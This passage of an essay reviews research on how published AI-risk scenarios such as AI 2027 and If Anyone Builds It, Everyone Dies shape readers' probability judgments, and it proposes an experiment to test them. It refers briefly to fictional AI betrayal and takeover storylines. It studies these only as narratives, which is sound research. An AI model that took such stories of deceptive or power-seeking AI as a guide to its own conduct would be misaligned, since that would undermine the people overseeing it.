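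Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, proposed that people often judge the probability of an event by imagining how it could come about. The event seems likely if they can easily imagine a path to it from the present, and unlikely if the path requires strange coincidences. A published scenario gives readers a path, so they don't have to imagine one themselves.

In 1982 the two psychologists tested how this affects forecasts. Their participants were students at the University of British Columbia and forecasters, mostly professional analysts, attending a congress in Istanbul. They asked some participants for the probability that an event would happen in 1983, and others for the probability of the same event together with a possible cause.

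| Event | Who estimated it | Average estimate, event alone | Average estimate, with the cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (cause: an earthquake in California) | 245 students | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations (cause: a Russian invasion of Poland) | 115 forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% (cause: a dramatic rise in oil prices) | The same forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |

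The estimates with a cause should have been lower, or at most equal. Every future in which Russia invades Poland and relations break down is also a future in which relations break down. For any two events,

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The conjunction fallacy is judging a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone. The forecasters' estimates differed by a factor of more than three, although many of the forecasters had used scenarios in their work.

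However, no forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. People who read only about the break in relations may not have thought of Poland, and thinking of it could reasonably have raised their estimate. The experiment shows that adding a cause makes an event seem more likely, but it doesn't show which estimate was more accurate. A story about AI could correct an underestimate in the same way.

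The mistake people made in another of their experiments is harder to excuse. Students bet on a sequence of die rolls and could win $25 if it came up. Of the 125 who played for real money, 65% chose a longer sequence over a shorter one it contained, even though the longer one could never come up without the shorter one. When the psychologists showed 88 other students the argument for the shorter sequence, 76% accepted it, so many people can recognise the mistake once somebody explains it.

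Kahneman and Tversky also suggested, as hypotheses to be tested, that the simulation heuristic makes people overestimate the probability of an outcome when one convincing story leads to it, and underestimate it when the outcome could come about in many ways that each look unlikely. People would also overestimate the likelihood of dramatic turning points and underestimate that of slow change. If so, readers will find Agent-4's betrayal more believable than the slow loss of influence in *Gradual Disempowerment*, whichever is more probable. Kahneman and Tversky noticed informally that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on how many links it has, which would explain why a ten-step story with an 11% chance can still convince people.

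In a study of how people imagine events going differently, more than 120 students read about a man killed at a crossroads and completed the sentence "If only...". Many changed his route or the time he left work. Nobody suggested that he might have arrived two or three seconds earlier, though that would have saved him. People tended to change whatever was unusual in the story back to normal and leave arbitrary quantities alone. A reader of *AI 2027* will probably imagine the committee voting the other way much more readily than each doubling of the time horizon taking 5% less time than the last instead of 10% less, although the second change could delay everything by years.

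### One story or several

Reading several scenarios doesn't automatically solve the problem. During almost 20 years of research for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock asked experts to estimate the probabilities of three possible outcomes of a political or economic event, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. The three probabilities should add up to 100%, but when experts worked through scenarios, their estimates added up to more.

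Suppose an expert gives three outcomes probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Thinking through a story for each makes it easier to imagine, so her estimates rise to 65%, 50% and 35%. These add up to 150%, and scaling them back to a total of 100% gives about 43%, 33% and 23%. The exercise has made her less sure of the outcome she thought most likely, which is an improvement if she was too sure before and a mistake otherwise.

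Suppose instead that she reads one vivid story, about the third outcome. Her estimates become 60%, 30% and 35%, or 48%, 24% and 28% after rescaling. The third outcome has gained 18 points, compared with 13 when she considered all three, merely because somebody wrote about it and nobody wrote about the others. That is why a single story is the most exposed to these effects. Its ending gets all the help that detail can give, and readers have no rival story to show them how cheap that help is. (Authors are exposed too, as the AI Futures Project admits when it warns that writing a scenario can make people overconfident.)

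One simple precaution is to have people check that their probabilities for all the options add up to 100%. *Better forecasting*, an online chapter on research into prediction, describes a tournament whose organisers trained some forecasters in scenario development for less than an hour a year. The organisers taught them to consider best and worst cases, but also to make this check. An author who publishes a single scenario could at least ask readers to write down the alternatives before they start reading.

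### The benefits of building scenarios

The evidence that scenarios help comes mostly from people who built them or used them in a structured exercise. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that working with scenarios led people to give wider confidence ranges, which are meant to contain the true figure with a stated probability, such as 90%. People usually make these ranges too narrow, so wider ones are often a good sign. But a range can also be too wide to be useful, such as a forecast that AI will automate research between next year and the year 3000. To show that scenarios improved the ranges, a researcher would have to wait and count how often the true figure fell inside them.

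Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether an option is described as a gain or a loss. For example, a manager may favour a plan described as saving 200 of 600 jobs but reject the same plan described as losing 400. In their experiment, management students who went through a full scenario planning process showed less of this bias. This is a benefit, but people who are less swayed by wording can still hold wrong beliefs about AI.

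Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) worked with experts who had to judge long-range investments. Using several scenarios did not make these experts more or less confident overall. They thought better of an investment if it proved useful in the scenario they had just used, and worse of it if it didn't. After using several scenarios, they tended to prefer more flexible investments. Of the three results, the effect of the scenario just used is the most relevant to published AI narratives, because it suggests that a single scenario pushes people towards whatever works in that scenario. A minister who has read only *AI 2040* may think better of chip inspections, while one who has read only the Citrini story may think better of unemployment insurance.

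Experiments like these are rare. Bradfield (2012), in *Scenario success criteria*, found that much of the literature on scenario planning consists of practitioners' anecdotes, with few empirical studies to confirm the benefits they describe. He then watched groups of MBA students build scenarios for an imaginary client and saw common mental shortcuts affect their work. He warns that a group in a hurry will do little more than combine factors it already knew about.

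Readers of AI narratives have even less protection than those students, since someone who reads *AI 2027* alone has nobody to argue with. Wright and colleagues want scenario methods to include devil's advocacy and open argument between people who disagree, because having to defend a view exposes its weak points.

### Writing a story and reading one

In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) directly compared writing a scenario with reading one, though not on AI risk. They ran one experiment on cuts to American science funding, with 1,007 people, and another on cyberattacks on satellites, with 894. Participants in the writing group told an AI system about their lives, then spent about six minutes using it to write a story in which the policy problem affected them personally. The reading group read an expert's story on the same subject. A third group used the system to write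 about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

The differences in the table are measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The first two columns of numbers come from Ashkinaze and colleagues. The last column is the second minus the first, a rough estimate of the effect of reading.

| Outcome | Writing compared with reading | Writing compared with unrelated writing | Reading compared with unrelated writing |
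|---|---|---|---|
| How close the science problem felt | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| How close the satellite problem felt | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Support for science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 | −0.06 |
| Support for satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.13 |

Reading made both problems feel much closer but hardly changed what people wanted done about them. Readers of the science story were no more supportive of funding than people who had written about a celebrity. Writing increased support more than reading did, at least for satellites, where the average writer was more supportive than about 70% of the readers (a difference of 0.54 standard deviations).

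The two groups differed in more than whether they wrote or read. The writers' stories were about their own lives, and in the science experiment the plots also differed. The writers faced a 14-month wait for a specialist, while the readers learned about a girl whom a new treatment had cured of cancer. The researchers also measured support for a particular policy, which can rise without anyone reconsidering a belief. Still, the results are a reason not to apply evidence from workshops to people who only read. They also suggest that people who know little about a subject are the easiest to influence, since writing had almost no effect on support among those who already knew something about science funding.

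### Experiments on warnings about AI

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read *AI 2027*, *AI 2040*, the Sable story or any other narrative graded here. The closest study is a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), which gave each participant one of four texts at random. One was an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of a rapid approach to superintelligence, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario. The others were a summary of alignment worries by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay by Bill Joy about dangerous technologies, and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

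Field found no significant change from any of the texts. But of the 111 experts who took part, only 87 got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a researcher needs roughly

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)²

people in each. With 22 people, d is about 0.84, larger than any effect on policy support in the experiments on science and satellites. Asking the same people twice makes a test more sensitive, but Field could still easily have missed a moderate effect. The written comments are informative, though. One expert, evidently responding to Aschenbrenner, dismissed the argument as the kind of extrapolation that Ray Kurzweil used in his books. Experts rated Russell's plainer text as the most convincing.

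A public event at Harvard gives some evidence on whether the case made in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* changes minds. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience before and after Soares summarised the book's case for 13 minutes, discussed it with Kestin for 35 and answered questions. Among the 89 people whose two sets of answers they matched, the average probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these people, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

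Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The groups had started with similar estimates, so by the end of the evening the newcomers were more worried than the experts. The newcomers may have heard a good argument for the first time, and they may not yet have heard the best replies.

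The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. People may also feel they ought to agree with a speaker they have just heard. Even if the shift was genuine, we cannot tell how much the Sable story contributed, because the event was about the book's whole argument. The audience also became more confident in its estimates, by 0.3 on a five-point scale, whereas Schoemaker's scenarios made people less sure of what they knew.

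For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited paid participants online rather than from the audience of a talk, and excluded those who failed a reading test. In one part of the study, 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. The data on society were about 147,000 times as likely if views had shifted as if they hadn't. For safety testing the figure was 37. The result was inconclusive on whether readers had changed their views about people losing control of AI.

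The safety testing result is weaker than it looks, because participants answered different questions before and after reading, and the later ones may have invited more pessimistic answers. The question about society was the same both times, so the clearest change was in participants' general opinion of AI. That is a poor measure of challenge, which concerns particular beliefs. The rest of the study compared texts that describe AI in human terms with texts that avoid this, and found little or no difference between them. Describing a scenario's AI as "wanting" something may therefore matter less than critics think.

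The largest study tested the common complaint that takeover stories distract people from harm AI already does. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, except for a control group that saw no headlines.

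Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms didn't fall consistently. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests, but the larger third experiment found no such drop. Present harms remained the greater worry throughout. These results are good evidence against the complaint that takeover stories distract the public from present harms. They don't settle whether the stories distract legislators, who have limited time to divide among issues, and a headline contains very little narrative.

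Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that stories like *AI 2027* don't work on the public at all. They suggest that people underestimate exponential growth and therefore find the scenario unrealistic. They didn't test this. Instead, they asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 short messages, four at a time, and pick the ones most and least likely to make them act. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The ranking is useful for mobilising the public, which is the aim of the lead organisation, the Seismic Foundation.

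The ranking is little evidence of whether scenarios challenge their readers, and may even be misleading. People respond to a message about jobs partly because they are already worried about jobs. A campaigner should build on what an audience already believes, but a scenario writer who wants to challenge that audience has to find which of its beliefs are wrong. The ranking is also compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's results, since a headline can make people think a catastrophe is more likely without making them want to sign a petition.

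### Testing a grade for challenge

A pass for challenge shows only that a text contains a reason for doubt, not that readers noticed, accepted or remembered it. A change of mind wouldn't prove the grade right either, because the drama might have caused it. For example, the race ending of *AI 2027* could make policymakers more afraid of AI without weakening their belief that the first country to build superintelligence would control it.

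An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would begin by measuring several beliefs, including that one, and recruit people who hold it. They would then assign each person at random to one of four texts of equal length:

- a shortened version of the race ending
- a set of three structurally different futures, one of which is the race ending
- a plain argument that winning the race may not bring control, with no characters or plot
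- an article about something else

The last group is essential because people chosen for a strong opinion tend to give a slightly milder answer when asked again, even if they have read nothing relevant. Without a comparison, this change would look like persuasion.

Before readers see the texts, graders who don't know the purpose of the study would mark whether each text challenges each belief. The race ending should pass for the belief about control by the winner and fail for the belief about the speed of AI progress, which it takes for granted. If the grades are valid, readers' confidence in the first belief should fall more than their confidence in the second. If both shift equally, or only the second shifts, the graders have been measuring something other than challenge.

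Giving some readers only the plain argument shows whether it can change their minds without the story. To detect the effects of vividness, researchers would ask for the probability of each of several mutually exclusive outcomes separately and check whether the answers add up to more than 100%. They could also ask some readers about a takeover and others about a takeover following a Chinese theft of model weights, and check whether the second group gives a higher probability. It would be best to ask in how many of 100 possible futures each event happens. People commit the conjunction fallacy much less often when asked this way, so any excess that remained would be harder to blame on the wording.

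A realistic effect might be 0.2 standard deviations. By the formula above, each group then needs

2 × (2.8 / 0.2)² = 392

people, or 1,568 in all. The studies of AI warnings measured beliefs soon after the reading or the talk, so a second survey a month later would add a good deal. If a quarter of the participants dropped out by then, the researchers would have to start with about 2,100.

Online volunteers are easy to recruit in large numbers, but few of them make policy. Officials are harder to reach, but researchers could study them at the British workshops on the Government Office for Science's scenarios. The organisers could ask participants for their views beforehand, give half of them the scenarios and the other half a plain briefing with the same arguments, and ask again before the discussion starts.
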